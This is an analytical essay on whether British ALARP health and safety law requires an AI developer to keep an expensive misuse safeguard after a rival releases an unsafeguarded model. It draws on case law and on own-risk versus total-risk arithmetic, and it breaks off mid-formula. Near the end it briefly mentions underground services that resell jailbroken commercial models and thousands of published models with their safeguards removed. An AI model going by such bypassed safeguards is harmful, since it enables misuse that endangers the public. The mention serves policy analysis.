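# Own-undertaking risk and total societal risk: which one an AI developer must reduce

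## The duty to reduce risk and the two ways to measure it

A company that develops a large AI model can limit the harm people do with it by adding safeguards, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests, access checks, protection against theft of the model, and monitoring of customer use. Safeguards cost money, and some make the product worse for honest users. Suppose a developer has built a safeguard that works well but is expensive to run. Before the developer deploys it, a rival releases a similarly capable model without a comparable safeguard. People who are stopped from misusing the first model can now turn to the rival's instead. Does the first developer still have to deploy its safeguard?

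Under a long-established standard in British health and safety law, an organisation must reduce the risks that its own work creates, and it may leave out a measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. Several AI companies instead assess how much a model adds to a danger to which rivals also contribute, and their safety policies allow them to relax safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model without them. The two approaches can give opposite answers about whether the same safeguard is required, because they measure different risks.

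### What "reasonably practicable" means

The duty holder is the person or organisation on whom the law places a safety duty. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, describes the duty holder as whoever "creates the risk". The duty holder's undertaking is the business or activity it conducts, such as running a railway or refining oil. An AI developer's undertaking would most naturally be training models and offering them to customers.

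The main statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, qualifies most of its duties with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists prefer "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. Some later law uses the specialists' wording. Regulation 29 of the 2015 offshore safety case regulations, *Duty to control risk*, requires a duty holder whose activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident to reduce that risk as low as is reasonably practicable, if necessary by suspending the activity until the risk is under control.

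The usual answer to how low the risk must be goes back to a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* recounts that a miner was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him, and that his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

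In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith explained what such proof involves. "Reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", and the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner discharges the burden of proof by showing that the risk is insignificant in relation to the sacrifice, so that the two are grossly disproportionate. If the owner cannot show this, it should have taken the measure.

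This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Let *C* be the sacrifice and *B* the value of the harm averted, both in money. In ordinary analysis, a measure is justified when *B* exceeds *C*. Under ALARP, the duty holder must adopt the measure unless *C* exceeds *k* × *B*, where *k* is a factor greater than one. The law can therefore require a measure that costs more than the value of the harm it averts. According to HSE, the duty holder adopts measures by default and leaves out only those whose sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

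The factor *k* has no fixed value. HSE says in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no algorithm of its own. It does report the rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors start from, which are a factor of up to three for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, a factor of two where the risk is low and ten where it is high. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major industrial hazards, also expects a factor of at least ten where the risk is close to unacceptable. The larger the initial risk, the more a duty holder must be ready to spend to remove a given amount of it. The judgment therefore depends on both the amount of risk a measure removes and the level of risk beforehand, and changing how risk is measured may change both.

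HSE also sets out which costs count in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. It includes the costs that a duty holder cannot avoid in carrying out the measure: installation, operation, maintenance, and any loss of productivity that follows directly. It does not consider the duty holder's ability to pay, so a struggling firm must meet the same standard as a rich one. HSE's stated reason is that duty holders should compete on a level playing field.

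Most cases are settled without a computation. Inspectors compare what a duty holder does with recognised good practice, which HSE defines as standards it has judged to satisfy the law. Where a technology is too new to have fully established good practice, the duty holder follows whatever exists and then weighs risk against sacrifice from first principles for each further measure. Safeguards on the most capable AI models seem to fall into this category. HSE also warns its staff not to assume that a high standard is ALARP merely because a few employers have adopted it. It would be odd if adoption by a few employers gave a low standard more authority, though HSE does not discuss that case.

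### How firm the test is

Lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion must be "gross". Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality*, point out that *Edwards* was a civil claim for compensation, decided long before the 1974 Act created criminal offences, and that the court had too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice to apply its own formula. Five years after *Edwards*, the House of Lords considered the phrase "reasonably practicable" again in *Marshall v Gotham*, and none of the judges mentioned gross disproportion. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire claimed for hearing loss. The Court of Appeal insisted that the disproportion must be gross, as Old Square Chambers' *Baker v. Quantum* (2009) reports, but the UK Supreme Court reversed its decision in 2011. Lord Mance, who found for the employers, called the gross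 disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. The two dissenting judges referred to the test without making that criticism.

Elliott and Appleby would drop the word. They argue that a criminal conviction ought to require a worse lapse than a civil claim does, and that a test so strongly in favour of spending on safety does the reverse. HSE has kept the test. This dispute matters less than it may seem for the developer with the expensive safeguard, because it concerns the size of *k*, which sets how strongly the test favours safety. Whether *k* is ten or barely above one, somebody still has to decide which risk to weigh against the safeguard's cost.

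ALARP still requires weighing risk against sacrifice, but the official guidance on it is under revision. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing the ALARP guidelines it gives its inspectors and did not intend to change the principles of the 2001 framework. The pressure for change has come mainly from the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that many stakeholders wanted a re-evaluation of how regulators and companies apply ALARP. In November 2025 the government published guidance with nine principles for applying it in the nuclear sector, according to *Unlocking the future* by the law firm Burges Salmon.

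An AI developer may well face the ALARP test even if HSE never inspects it, because researchers have begun to apply the test to AI through safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough within a stated scope. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases to developers deciding whether to deploy a model and to the regulators who oversee them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses ALARP in these cases because the usual method of multiplying probability by severity gives no guidance on existential catastrophe, where even a negligible probability appears to yield an infinite risk. ALARP offers a way to judge safety despite this problem.

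### Own risk, total risk and marginal share

HSE defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause its adverse effects, together with a measure of those effects. Multiplying each possible outcome's likelihood by its severity and adding the results gives expected harm. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the ALARP principle to neural networks and other complex models, and similarly defines model risk as the expected adverse impact of outputs that are wrong or misused. Neither definition covers what to do when several organisations offer the same dangerous product or service.

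Own-undertaking risk, or own risk (*O*), is the expected harm that comes about through the developer's own models and activities. If a criminal uses the developer's model to plan an attack, the harm counts toward *O* even if a rival's model would have worked just as well.

Total societal risk, or total risk, is the expected harm of the same kind from all developers and all other sources together. Call it *T*. Write *R* for the part of it that comes about without the developer's models or activities, through rivals' models, textbooks or anything else. Then

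*T* = *O* + *R*.

No single developer controls *T*. A developer that wants to steer by total risk therefore has to work with the difference that it makes to the total, which is its marginal share:

*M* = *T*(with the developer) − *T*(without the developer).

Without the developer there is no own risk, so the same quantity can be written as

*M* = *O* + [*R*(with the developer) − *R*(without the developer)].

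The bracket is the effect of the developer's presence on harm through everyone else. If some misusers of its model would otherwise have used a rival's, the bracket is negative and the marginal share is smaller than own risk. The bracket can also be positive, for example when the developer's releases push competitors to hurry and cut corners. The developer then adds more to total risk than its own risk alone.

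An ALARP judgment concerns one measure at a time, so the version for a single safeguard matters most. Let Δ*O* be the amount by which the safeguard lowers own risk, and Δ*T* the amount by which it lowers total risk. Let *D* be the extra harm that comes about through other sources because the safeguard exists. Then

Δ*T* = Δ*O* − *D*.

The main contributor to *D* is switching, in which a would-be misuser turns to another model after one refuses. If nobody switches, *D* is zero and the safeguard reduces total risk by as much as it reduces the developer's own risk. If every refused misuser switches and does the same damage elsewhere, *D* equals Δ*O*, and the safeguard lowers the developer's own risk without changing total risk. Δ*T* is the safeguard's marginal share, which can be very different from the developer's, since a company can add a great deal to total risk while one particular filter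 on its model reduces that risk very little.

Every marginal share depends on a baseline, the state of the world it is measured against. A developer can compare the world that contains its model with a world that has no AI models, or with one that already has its rivals' models. Under the second baseline, a developer's marginal share may shrink each time a rival releases something comparable, even though the developer's own model has not changed. ALARP guidance uses "baseline" in a narrower sense. For HSE, it is normally the present situation in the duty holder's undertaking, before the new measure.

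### Two questions in one argument

In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE told operators of major hazard sites to ask themselves "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and then "Why have I not done it?" (COMAH is the set of British regulations on major accident hazards.) The developer in the opening case can answer the first question with the safeguard. It might answer the second by arguing that misusers now have the rival's model, so the safeguard would prevent nothing and the developer need not pay for it.

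That reply conflates a factual claim with a claim about the standard. The factual claim is that the rival's release has made Δ*T* close to zero. Whether this is true depends on how many refused misusers would switch, how well the rival's model would serve them, and whether the harm requires a misuser at all. The release may also affect own risk, for instance if misusers abandon the guarded model for the unguarded one. These are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between types of harm.

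The claim about the standard is that the change in total risk, Δ*T*, is the amount to weigh against the cost of the safeguard. Evidence about misusers cannot establish this claim. Someone can accept that the safeguard would barely change total risk and still hold that the developer must install it, because the duty covers harm that comes about through the developer's own undertaking. Someone else can think total risk is the right measure and still require the safeguard, because they expect few misusers to switch to an alternative.

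Asquith did not choose between these positions in *Edwards*, and he had no reason to. Securing the side of the roadway would have protected the miner without moving the risk to another company's pit, so Δ*O* and Δ*T* were equal and "quantum of risk" could mean either. Switching makes them differ, and the formula alone does not determine which to use.

In *Edwards* the burden of proof lay on the mine owner, and a developer that relies on a rival's release to justify leaving out a safeguard would carry the same burden. Even if total risk is the right measure, the developer would have to show that misusers switching to the rival's model would cancel most of the safeguard's benefit. A plausible story about where misusers might go would not be enough. Where uncertainty is large, or the worst case would put many people in danger, HSE expects duty holders to err on the side of precaution by carrying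 out any measure that looks reasonable on its face.

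## What the law counts as a risk of one's own undertaking

Courts use the formula from *Edwards* to weigh risk against sacrifice, but it does not specify whose risk counts. Section 3(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is more specific. It protects people who do not work for the duty holder, such as visitors, neighbours and the general public, so it is the closest provision to the misuse of an AI model. It obliges every employer, "so far as is reasonably practicable", to run "his undertaking in such a way as to ensure" that these people "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". Courts have interpreted most of these phrases, usually in cases where somebody had been hurt.

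### Conducting an undertaking

In June 1990 Associated Octel had shut down its chemical plant at Ellesmere Port for annual maintenance, and an outside firm was repairing the lining of a tank. One of the firm's workers, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket. His light bulb broke, the vapour caught fire, and he was severely burned. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996), Octel argued that it had no case to answer because it had no right to control how independent contractors did their work.

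In the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann replied that Octel had confused liability for another person's wrong with a duty of its own. An employer must conduct its business without creating risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. If it hires a contractor for part of that business, it must insist on whatever reasonably practicable conditions will avoid those risks. Octel had a system of work permits for this purpose but ran it carelessly, and it had given Mr Cuthbert neither a safe lamp nor a closed container for the acetone. The duty depended on whether the activity was part of Octel's undertaking, which is a question of fact for a jury. Octel's undertaking was running a chemical plant, and having the tank repaired was part of that.

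An AI developer therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that someone else directly caused the harm. But *Octel* is of limited help to a prosecutor, because the contractor was on Octel's site at Octel's request, whereas a misuser is a stranger who breaks the developer's terms. HSE says in its guidance on enforcing section 3 that it is "very important", though not always decisive, whether the duty holder can control both the conditions of work and the place of the activity.

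On that view, how a developer offers its model could matter a great deal. When customers reach the model through the developer's own service, the developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. When the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model), it gives up most of this control. It might argue that whatever happens afterwards is no longer its undertaking. A prosecutor could reply that publishing the weights was part of the undertaking, and that the developer chose to give up control.

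*EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009) helps the prosecutor here because it shows that a danger a company leaves behind can count as a danger from the conduct of its undertaking. EGS, a small company, had fitted the electrical components to the gates of a new block of flats. In April 2006, a nine-year-old boy visiting his grandparents there leaned through a 16-centimetre gap beside the closed gates and pressed the exit button on the inner face of the pillar. The gates opened, narrowed the gap and crushed him. EGS had installed its equipment before the boy came to the gates, but the Court of Appeal still held that it had a case to answer under section 3.

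### Exposure to a risk

The meaning of "risk" comes from a 1993 Court of Appeal decision, which held that a possibility of danger is enough. Two cooling towers at a Science Museum building had contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Nobody had fallen ill, and the museum argued that the prosecution had shown no actual risk to the public. According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the court thought that requiring actual danger would lead to a "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act. On this reading, a developer could breach section 3 before anyone had misused its model.

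In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords settled what a prosecutor has to prove. Shaun Riley had died on a construction site in January 2003 when his dumper truck tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. There were no witnesses, and according to CMS's *R v Chargot*, investigators never established the precise cause. Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse* explains that the parties disputed whether the prosecution had to identify particular acts or omissions by the companies or only show that a risk of injury existed.

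Lord Hope decided for the prosecution. The employer's duty is to achieve a result, so the prosecutor need only show that the employer did not achieve it. Where someone has been hurt, the facts of the injury will often be enough to show this. Where nobody has, the prosecutor must identify the particular risk and prove it with evidence. Under section 3, the prosecutor may also have to show how the defendant's way of running its business was liable to affect the person concerned. A charge that a model had "increased the danger of terrorism" would be too vague. The prosecutor would have to say what the model enables, for whom, and how this endangers other people.

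Lord Hope also said that the Act concerns material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones. The Court of Appeal relied on this in *EGS*, where the trial judge had stopped the case partly because he saw no sufficient connection between the company's conduct and the accident. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the offence lies in exposing people to risk, and the prosecution need not prove that the company caused the death. It thought the judge had treated a criminal prosecution as if it were a civil claim for damages, and had also been wrong to require proof that the risk was foreseeable.

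In 2011 the court softened its view of foreseeability. Deciding appeals by the companies Tangerine and Veolia together, it held that foreseeability does help to determine whether a material risk exists, as Local Government Lawyer's *Controlled risks* reports. It did not change its position on causation. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* quotes Lord Justice Hughes as saying that causation of the injury is not an ingredient of the offence. Causation does bear on the sentence, which the judge decides.

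This undercuts the simplest version of the argument from a rival's release, which is that an attacker would have used another model anyway. That argument is about what caused the attack, but under section 3 the prosecutor does not have to prove that the developer's model caused an attack, or that an attack took place at all.

The developer could still argue that it exposed nobody because everyone was already exposed. That defence depends on the word "thereby", which ties the exposure to the way the employer runs its undertaking. The word is more naturally read as referring to the source of an exposure than to how much safer people would be if the employer shut down. On that reading, the statute is about own-undertaking risk. But no judge in these cases had to choose between the two readings, because in none of them would the danger have moved to another source if the defendant had been more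 careful.

### The defendant's burden

Once the prosecution has proved beyond reasonable doubt that there was exposure to a material risk, section 40 of the Act shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. The High Court's *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003) sets out the section's wording, which requires the defendant to prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact ...". The standard for this is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

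*Smith* also shows how little can be enough to give a defendant a case to answer. A passenger was riding through the airport on a buggy when a fire door began to close on her. She put out her hand, and a screw sticking out about three millimetres from the door caught her ring and stripped the skin from her finger. A magistrates' court dismissed the case for lack of evidence of a risk, but the High Court found that a protruding screw on a door that closed when it should not was enough for the airport to have a case to answer.

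Section 40 leaves a careful employer a defence. In *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), a gas fitter had been negligent, but his employer could still try to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable to protect the public, according to LCCSA's summary. A developer whose well-designed filter failed to stop a determined misuser should have the same defence. A developer that left the filter out because of a rival's release would have to prove that installing it was not reasonably practicable.

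### Risks outside the duty holder's control

The courts in these cases did not decide whether the extra danger from switching belongs in that judgment. HSE has considered a very similar problem involving trains. Appendix 3 of HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* explains which risks HSE, when designing regulations, would normally expect duty holders to consider. The risks must arise from reasonably foreseeable events and behaviour, and they must be under the duty holder's control. HSE takes control to mean that the risks are present in the conduct of the undertaking and that the employer can eliminate or control them.

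HSE gives the example of a railway operator considering a fare rise. Some passengers might then travel by car, which is more dangerous, so the rise could put more people at risk overall. HSE says the operator need not consider this, because fares are only one of many things that determine how people travel and the operator does not control the others. For the same reasons, HSE adds, operators could not in practice work out the effect on overall risk. HSE says it would, however, be "quite proper for Government", as opposed to HSE itself, to consider the matter.

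The parallel with AI is close. Suppose the higher fares pay for a safety measure that lowers the railway's own risk by Δ*O*, and the passengers who move to the roads create extra harm *D*. The operator in HSE's example is responsible for Δ*O* and can leave *D* to the government. If a developer is in the same position, its calculation also excludes the harm that refused misusers do with a rival's model, and the benefit of its filter is the whole reduction in its own risk.

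HSE wrote that the operator *need not* look at the roads, but it did not forbid the operator from doing so to justify leaving a measure out. HSE deals separately with safety measures that transfer risk to other people. The railway example means that duty holders do not have to answer for choices they do not control. Further argument is needed to show that duty holders may not raise those choices themselves.

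HSE was also too pessimistic in thinking that operators could not assess the diversion. Evans and Addison (2009) estimated it in *Interactions between rail and road safety in Great Britain*. They used National Travel Survey data on journeys from 1999 to 2001 to build a statistical model of how people choose between train and car, and combined the model with casualty rates for each way of travelling.

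Car travel killed about ten times as many travellers per kilometre as rail. Yet moving a whole journey from rail to car raised expected deaths, among travellers and other people, only from 82 to 180 per billion journeys. The difference was smaller for whole journeys because rail passengers also have to get to and from the station, mostly on foot, and walking accounted for 65% of their own door-to-door risk of death. About 39% of rail journeys were by people without a household car or a driving licence, who could not easily switch. Evans and Addison estimated that a 5% fare rise would move roughly 15 million of the billion rail journeys each year to the roads.

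They then tested two imaginary packages of safety measures. One cuts the risk to everyone on or near the railway by 10% and raises fares by 0.5%. The other, which resembles an expensive system for preventing train collisions, cuts the risk by 10% for passengers only and raises fares by 5%.

| Change in deaths per billion rail journeys | Cheaper package | Expensive package |
|---|---|---|
| Intended saving on the railway | −3.32 | −1.26 |
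| Fewer rail journeys | −0.04 | −0.47 |
| Fewer journeys to and from stations | −0.07 | −0.71 |
| More car journeys | +0.27 | +2.63 |
| Total | −3.16 | +0.19 |

With the cheaper package, rail passengers switching to driving cancel about 5% of the intended saving in lives, so it hardly matters whether one counts own risk or total risk. With the expensive package, the switch cancels the whole saving and slightly increases total deaths. That increase is uncertain, because Evans and Addison find a small net saving if the passengers who switch are a quarter safer than the average car user.

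The expensive package would fail an ALARP test even without counting its effect on the roads. It would cost about £130 million a year, or tens of millions of pounds for each death prevented, when the official value of preventing a death was £1.3 million. Evans and Addison conclude that diversion strengthens the case against it only modestly. In this example, an operator that ignored the roads would not have made a harmful investment, because it would already have rejected the package by weighing the cost against its own risk.

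It is not entirely clear how much authority the railway example still has. *Reducing risks, protecting people* is now in the National Archives. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines and moving the document's Tolerability of Risk framework to new web pages. HSE still relies on that framework, which sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, but its assurances that the principles stand do not mention Appendix 3. The document was never guidance for duty holders, and it would not bind a court. It is good evidence only of how the regulator has understood the limits of the duty.

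### A danger that is already everywhere

A developer's best legal argument comes from an accident at a private school. A three-year-old boy jumped from some steps in the playground, injured his head, and died after catching the infection MRSA in hospital. A jury convicted the headmaster under section 3, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in 2008. The case digest *Regina v Porter* quotes Lord Justice Moses, who said that no single test distinguishes a real risk from a hypothetical one, but that some facts are important. Children had used the steps day after day with the same supervision and no recorded accident. The steps had no construction faults, and the playground was full of other places to jump from. It was also relevant that the risk was an everyday one, because this helped determine whether the way the headmaster ran the school had exposed the boy to it.

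Appendix 3 has a similar limit. HSE would not normally make employers consider risks that are trivial or that come from "routine activities associated with life in general".

The developer can use this to argue that, once several companies offer models of similar ability, the danger that somebody will misuse one is part of ordinary life. People face that danger whether or not this developer releases its model, so on this argument the release does not expose them to any risk. The argument also helps the developer procedurally. The prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that there is a relevant risk, and a developer who denies that there is one would not have to prove anything under section 40.

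But a common risk isn't always trivial. The playground steps in *Porter* posed a danger that was both ordinary and very small, and Lord Hope, in *Chargot*, described *Porter* as an exceptional case about risks that are not material. *EGS* was closer to a case of an industry settling on a low standard. A managing director from a leading supplier testified that it was common practice to put the exit button on the inner face of the pillar, and an HSE specialist agreed that no standard prohibited it. The Court of Appeal still thought a jury should decide whether the button had exposed people to a material risk. It noted that the common practice might not extend to gates with a gap large enough for a child.

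The argument also relies on too broad an idea of a routine activity. Walking down steps is routine, and receiving a fraudulent email may be too, but helping someone culture a dangerous pathogen is not, no matter how many models can do it.

HSE's own limit has an exception that makes matters harder for the developer. Employers must still consider everyday risks if their work "compounds" them, or if there is evidence that the risks are of significant relevance to the work. HSE does not define "compounds". If a company compounds a risk whenever it opens another route to the same harm, a new model without safeguards qualifies. If it does so only when it leaves people worse off overall, what matters is the developer's marginal share, measured against a baseline that already includes its rivals' models. The second reading is the only real support for using total risk in the legal material, and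 even then the developer's model would have to add almost nothing. A model that is somewhat more capable, cheaper or easier to use than its rivals would compound the risk on either reading.

A developer might also argue that the risk comes from the misuser's decision and not from the developer's conduct. A swimming club won on roughly this ground in 2005, in *Hampstead Heath Winter Swimming Club and Another v Corporation of London*. The Corporation feared prosecution if it let adults swim without a lifeguard in a pond on Hampstead Heath. The judge held that the risks would result from the swimmers' informed choice and not from the permission to swim. However, the swimmers endangered only themselves, whereas the victim of an attack planned with an AI model did not choose the risk.

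Under water pollution law, a company can be liable for pollution even when a stranger's act set it off. The Empress Car Company kept diesel in a tank that drained into a Welsh river. Estates Gazette reports that an unknown person opened the tap, which had no lock, one night in March 1995. The courts convicted the company of causing the pollution, and the House of Lords dismissed its appeal. Lord Hoffmann's test was whether the stranger's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary, and only an extraordinary act would have cleared the company. The case arose under a different statute, built around the word "causes". Under such a test, though, a developer who insisted that misuse had become commonplace would strengthen the prosecution's case.

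### Several sources of one disease

Civil courts have had to decide how to treat a defendant that created only part of a danger, a question the section 3 cases never reached. It arose in claims over mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos fibres cause, often decades after the victim breathed them in. Many victims had worked for several employers who exposed them to asbestos, and scientists cannot tell whose fibres started the disease. Normally a claimant must prove that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach of duty. Each employer could defeat such a claim by arguing that another employer's fibres might have caused the disease.

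In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords refused to let them all escape liability, holding that a claimant need only prove that an employer had materially increased the risk of the disease. *Barker v Corus* (2006) concerned a man who had worked with asbestos for two companies and while self-employed. The Lords held that an employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the total risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, through the Compensation Act 2006. A victim can now recover full damages from any one responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the rest.

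*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) went further. Enid Costello died of mesothelioma after working in the office of a factory that made steel drums. Only one employer had exposed her to asbestos, and her other exposure came from the small amount in the general air. The trial judge estimated that the factory had raised her risk by 18%, from 24 cases in a million to about 28. The employer argued that it should be liable only if it had at least doubled her risk. The Supreme Court disagreed and held it liable in full, although only about 15% of her total risk had come from the factory.

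These judgments suggest that a party can be liable for a small contribution to a risk even when the background risk is large. In *Barker* the court used the employer's share of the total risk to set how much it had to pay, after accepting that it had breached its duty. The share played no part in deciding whether the employer should have protected its workers.

Still, the analogy with AI is imperfect. Asbestos exposures add up. If the drum factory had kept its air clean, Mrs Costello would not have breathed in more fibres elsewhere, so *D* is zero and the employer's own risk equals its marginal share. The cases therefore cannot show what a court would do about a risk that moves to a competitor when one company takes care. *Fairchild* is also an exception that judges made for victims who cannot prove what caused their disease, whereas an AI company's records may show exactly which model an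 attacker used.

### Whether section 3 reaches an AI developer

No court has applied section 3 to the release of an AI model, and a prosecutor who tried would have several disputes to win.

Territory would probably be the first issue. HSE regulates work activities in Great Britain, and most of the leading AI developers train and operate their models in the United States or China. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and several American developers have offices there, so HSE can plainly regulate part of their undertaking. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a decision made in San Francisco that exposes people in Manchester to a risk. The Act refers only in general terms to where people may be affected, and criminal statutes do not usually apply to conduct abroad unless Parliament has said so.

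Under *Octel*, whether an activity is part of a company's undertaking is a question of fact, and a jury would have little trouble finding that a company which sells access to models is conducting its business when it does so. The developer would have a stronger defence under section 6 of the Act, which covers those who design, make or supply articles for use at work. It could argue that Parliament meant that section to govern suppliers, and that a model which does not count as an "article" falls outside the Act altogether. This argument is weaker for a hosted service, which the developer keeps running, than for weights that it published once.

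Section 3 is also limited to health and safety. It would cover a model that helped someone make a poison or disable the controls of a power station, because people could die. It would not cover theft, loss of privacy or damage to elections, however serious, unless they also put someone's health or safety at risk. Several harms that worry AI companies would therefore fall outside it, even if the prosecutor won every other point.

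Finally, HSE might not want the case. It is developing its approach to AI, but it describes that work mainly in terms of AI used in the industries it regulates. Its enforcement policy gives low priority to the safety of consumer goods and goes back to a 1975 ministerial letter, which said that HSE was not responsible for the safety of products sold to the public. HSE's advice about regulatory bodies also gives more weight to cases where a body has created or aggravated a risk through its own undertaking than to cases where it has failed to reduce risks that others create. If HSE applied the same priority to a developer, it would give more weight to weaknesses in the developer's own model than to any failure to make up for weaknesses in a rival's model.

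## What a rival's release does to each quantity

A developer might weigh the cost of a safeguard against the resulting fall in its own risk, Δ*O*, or in total risk, Δ*T*. A rival's release of a similar model with weaker safeguards can shrink both reductions, though rarely equally. Much depends on whether the harm requires someone who wants to cause it, because that person can try another model after a refusal. By contrast, someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for it, and a model can escape its developer's control without a malicious user.

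### The arithmetic of misuse

Take one kind of serious misuse, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, and assume that every successful attack does the same damage. Let

- *n* be the number of attempts a year,
- *s* the share of those attempts that use developer A's model,
- *p*₁ the chance that an attempt succeeds with the help of an unsafeguarded model,
- *p*₀ the chance that it succeeds without one, and
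- *d* the fraction of refused misusers who switch to a rival's unsafeguarded model.

If A has no safeguard, misusers make *n*·*s* attempts a year with its model, and each succeeds with probability *p*₁. A perfect safeguard, which gives misusers no help at all, removes all of this harm from A's own risk:

Δ*O* = *n*·*s*·*p*₁.

The refused misusers do not all give up. A fraction *d* go to the rival and succeed as often as before. The others carry on without a model and succeed with probability *p*₀. The harm that reappears through other sources is therefore

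*D* = *n*·*s*·[*d*·*p*₁ + (1 − *d*)·*p*₀],

and subtracting it from Δ*O* gives the safeguard's effect on total risk:

Δ*T* = *n*·*s*·(1 − *d*)·(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Even if nobody switches, *D* is slightly above zero, because a few refused misusers succeed unaided. The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is how much a model helps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to estimate something similar in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), using the word "uplift" for how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it.

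Suppose misusers make ten attempts a year, *p*₁ is 1%, and *p*₀ is 0.1%. These invented numbers show how differently the two quantities can move.

| | A has no rival | Rival takes half of the misusers | Rival takes half, and all refused misusers switch | Rival attracts only new misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (*n*) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A's share (*s*) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
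| Switching (*d*) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fall in own risk (Δ*O*), attacks a year | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Fall in total risk (Δ*T*), attacks a year | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.018 |

Without a rival, A's safeguard lowers own risk by one successful attack every ten years and total risk by one every eleven years. Once the rival has taken half of the misusers, the safeguard lowers own risk by one attack every twenty years and total risk by about one every 111 years. Both reductions halve because half of the misusers have left A. The reduction in total risk then falls by a further factor of five because four in five of the people A refuses now turn to the rival. If all of them do, the safeguard doesn't reduce total risk, although it still lowers A's own risk by one attack every twenty years.

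A rival might instead attract people who would never have used A's model, for instance because the rival's model is free or has a reputation for refusing nothing. The rival's release lowers A's own risk only to the extent that misusers leave A's model. If the release brings in ten new attempts a year and takes none from A, misusers still make ten attempts a year with A's model, and the safeguard still lowers own risk by 0.10.

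Dividing one formula by the other shows what drives the two apart:

Δ*T* / Δ*O* = (1 − *d*)·(1 − *p*₀/*p*₁).

The number of attempts and A's share of them cancel out of the ratio. A small developer and a market leader that face the same rival should therefore discount their safeguards by the same proportion, if they discount them at all. In the example, the ratio drops from 0.9 to 0.18 when the rival arrives.

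In this example, total risk is 0.01 attacks a year with A's safeguard in place and no rival. It rises to 0.091 after the rival takes half of the misusers, and to 0.10 if A then drops its safeguard. Because the rival caused nearly all of this increase, A may be tempted to regard its own safeguard as pointless.

Real filters stop only some misusers. If those stopped were a random sample, Δ*O* and Δ*T* would both shrink in proportion, whatever rivals do, and the ratio between them would stay the same. But filters do not stop people at random. They probably stop the least persistent misusers, who may also be the least likely to look for another model. In that case an imperfect filter keeps more of its effect on total risk than the average rate of switching would suggest.

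### What full switching requires

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain when a developer can lower its safeguards to a rival's level without changing total misuse risk. Assuming the two models are equally capable, misusers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely.

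Awareness can fail when a misuser tries a famous model before an obscure one that would help more. It can also fail when a misuser is wrong about which model they are using. Researchers at Google Cloud describe underground services such as Xanthorox, whose sellers advertise an independent model but rely in part on jailbroken commercial ones, meaning models whose safeguards someone has bypassed. A misuser who buys such a service after a refusal may believe they have switched models but may still be using the one that refused them. In that case, the harm still counts toward the first developer's own risk.

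How hard it is for a misuser to switch models depends on which model they want. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The lack of skill matters less now that thousands of models are available with the safeguards already removed.

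Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, has an interest in this conclusion because it develops such models. The hardware requirement is real, but users don't have to meet it if the rival also runs the model as an online service open to anyone with an account.

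The rival's model must also be good enough. If it gives misusers a lower chance of success, *p*₂, the formula becomes

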